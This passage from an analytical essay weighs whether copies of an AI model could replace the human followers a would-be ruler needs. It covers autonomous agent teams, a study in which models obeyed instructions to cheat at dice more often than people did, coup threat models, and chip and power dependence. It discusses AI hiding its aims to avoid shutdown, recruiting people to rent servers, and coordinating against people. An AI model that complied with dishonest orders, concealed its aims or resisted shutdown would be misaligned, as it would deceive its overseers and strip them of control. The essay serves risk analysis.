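Other teams needed less supervision. Direct Message News' *Anthropic reported that Claude agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes dozens of agents that worked largely on their own for about eleven days and produced roughly 13 million lines of checked proof. Anthropic's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) describes how the researcher Nicholas Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run. The finished compiler could compile the Linux operating system.

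These teams show that copies can do a lot of skilled work, including work that would take human experts years. But people chose each goal and paid for the computing, and software could check most of the results, using Lean for the proofs and tests for the compiler. Aum's recruits were skilled too, but its biologists failed largely because they could not tell whether they had made what they wanted, and even a thousand copies might have the same difficulty.

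### Obeying dishonest instructions

Dictators' followers carry out orders that many people would refuse. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in Nature in 2025, Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues tested whether AI systems refuse dishonest instructions. In their main task, participants reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so they could gain by lying. In some experiments, participants wrote instructions for another person or a language model, such as GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to report the rolls for them.

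When instructed to cheat as much as possible, human agents complied 25 to 40 percent of the time, compared with about 60 to 95 percent for the models, depending on the model and the task. Warnings against cheating reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. The most effective warning explicitly forbade cheating in that specific task.

Delegation also made people less honest. About 95 percent of participants reported honestly when they did the task themselves, but more than 80 percent cheated when they delegated it by setting a machine's goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. Setting a goal let them get a dishonest result without telling the machine to lie.

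A difference in compliance matters more when a plan needs many participants. Suppose an order succeeds only if all ten subordinates obey it, and each obeys one time in three. If they decide independently, all ten will obey about once in 59,000 tries. Ten agents that each obey 80 percent of the time, also independently, will all obey in about 11 percent of tries. If the ten agents are copies of one model and always decide alike, they will all obey in 80 percent of tries.

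The experiments are weak evidence about serious crimes, though. Lying about dice for a small bonus does little harm, and a model that does so might still refuse to help kill someone. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since released many newer ones. The instructions also came from people, and Köbis and colleagues did not test whether agents would obey another AI. An AI might get similar compliance, since developers train agents to follow instructions. Agents that complied would be more like hired workers than devoted followers, because they would not need to share the AI's aims and some might not know what they were helping to do.

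### Soldiers and officials who refuse

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, why replacing people with AI could make it easier to seize power. They start from an idea much like La Boétie's, that a ruler depends on people who can refuse to help. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and other workers and obeyed one person, that person could rule without anyone else's consent.

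Such refusals helped end martial law in South Korea. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the army's special forces, later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag lawmakers out and that he had not done it. Yoon denied giving the order. Within three hours of the declaration, 190 lawmakers had gathered and voted to end martial law. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office the following April, gave part of the credit to soldiers and police who had carried out their duties half-heartedly. If the troops had been robots that followed every order, they would probably have cleared the building.

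People's refusal to take part does not always prevent mass harm. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army against protesters in Beijing. His superiors replaced him, and the army went in without him. The regimes of Hitler and Stalin also found many people willing to kill for them. Replacing human followers with AI would therefore remove a safeguard that often fails, though historians cannot say how many would-be dictators never tried because they expected people to refuse.

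Davidson and his co-authors are mainly concerned about human plotters, such as heads of state, military officers and the leaders of AI companies. They describe AI workforces that are openly loyal to a leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and small groups with exclusive access to powerful AI. But a misaligned AI could benefit from the same changes. If a government replaced its soldiers with AI to get a more obedient army, and the AI turned out to have aims of its own, it would already control the weapons and would not need to recruit anyone. Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez on the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours that whoever controls all the AI systems in the future "does not need humans".

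Replacing an army or a civil service with AI would take years, and legislatures could limit it. Davidson and his co-authors also recommend that developers train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups. A model that reliably refused would be a better safeguard than a frightened conscript, because every copy would refuse. But such training would help less against a misaligned AI, since its training has by definition failed to give it the aims its developers intended.

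### Shared faults

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 101 advisers vote on a yes-or-no question and each has a 60 percent chance of being right. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. If they are identical copies that always agree, the majority will be right only 60 percent of the time, the same as a single copy. In practice copies vary somewhat, but if they all get the same 30 percent of questions wrong, the majority can't be right more than 70 percent of the time.

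Carlini ran into this kind of problem with his 16 agents. They worked well in parallel while they had hundreds of separate tests to pass, but compiling Linux was one large task. The agents all hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's changes, so having 16 of them didn't help. They made progress again after Carlini used an existing compiler to divide the work. The two research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested on different papers also failed in similar ways.

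Human organisations can draw on people with more varied abilities than an AI's copies would have. When Hazmi and Mihdhar could not learn to fly, al Qaeda replaced them with men who had different abilities. If a subhuman AI could not do a job, a copy of it would probably fail too. The AI could give each copy different instructions or use a different company's model, but another model might not share its aims. The more similar a helper is to the AI, the more likely it is to share both its aims and its mistakes.

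Shared faults also help defenders, because a trick that exposes one copy will probably expose others. Investigators can test a copy thousands of times without alerting those still running, which police could not do with Asahara's followers.

### Separate aims

Karnofsky assumed that the copies would work together. This is plausible in one respect, because copies share the same training and initial dispositions. In his interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo imagined one to five companies each running a million copies of up to three of their best models. He thought only about ten minds would then make almost every decision. Such minds might be much more united than human movements. In the Taiping movement, for example, Yang Xiuqing used his trances to overrule Hong, and the purge that followed their rivalry destroyed the leadership. Copies of one model might have no such personal ambitions.

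But having the same aim is not always a reason to cooperate. Two people who both want to be king have the same aim, and it makes them enemies. If training gave a model the aim of getting the highest score on its own task, each copy would care about its own score, and might report another copy if that raised it. Copies cooperate more readily if they all want the same change in the world, no matter which of them brings it about.

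Copies can also behave differently because their instructions and experience differ. A company might use one copy to negotiate and another to check the first one's work, and each would act on what its user had asked for and what it had seen. Whether a misaligned aim would override those roles depends on how strongly training had instilled it. A fault that appears only in unusual situations might affect a few copies while the rest keep doing their jobs, including watching for misbehaviour.

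Different companies' models are even less likely to share aims. Karnofsky considered the objection that no single system could dominate because many companies and governments would have AI. He replied that a balance of power would not help if the AI systems all had different goals from people and were willing to cooperate against people. His conclusion follows, but it assumes that systems with different training would cooperate, and they might have as much reason to fear one another as to fear people.

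### Chips, electricity and factories

Copies need computers, which people own. The H100, a widely used AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second and draws up to 700 watts. At full speed it could run ten of Karnofsky's copies, so 317 million copies would need about 32 million chips. The chips alone would draw about 22 gigawatts, roughly the output of 22 large nuclear reactors. Newer chips would need less power for the same work, but idle time and cooling would add to the total. That many copies would occupy buildings that anyone could find and that utilities could disconnect.

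Karnofsky accepted that people's ability to switch off servers would make things harder for a hostile AI, but did not find this very reassuring. He thought a large population of AI systems could probably find some way to protect itself from shutdown, especially if systems around the world were cooperating. One way he suggested was to recruit people to rent property and servers for it. Copies were supposed to remove the need for human followers, but AI systems using this method would still need human help when they were weakest. A few people might be enough, and they might not know whom they were helping.

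Owners might also hesitate to turn off an AI that runs hospitals, payments and freight, because doing so could cause serious harm at once. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days because users complained, even though they had lost only a conversation partner. The more work people hand over to AI, the stronger the evidence they are likely to want before they stop it. An AI that did useful work and hid its aims would therefore be safer from shutdown than one that attacked early, though its owners could still investigate it while it kept running.

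Even an AI that nobody could switch off would depend on industry. Power stations need fuel and repairs, and chips eventually fail. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, mainly in Taiwan. It relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build, each with more than 100,000 parts from suppliers in many countries. About 4.7 million industrial robots were operating worldwide in 2024, but most repeat a narrow set of movements in one place and need people to maintain them. An AI that killed or drove away the people who do this work in the next few years would probably lose its electricity long before it could replace them.

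Dependence on industry is a much greater obstacle to lasting control than to killing, since an AI that did not care about surviving would not need a power grid afterwards. An AI that wanted to rule would have to keep people working until robots could do their jobs. Conquerors have often forced people to work. The Spaniards lived on Indigenous labour after the fall of Tenochtitlan, and Sauckel brought millions of foreign workers to Nazi Germany, most of them against their will. But both had soldiers and police to enforce their demands. An AI would need human enforcers, or machines that governments had already armed and put under its control.
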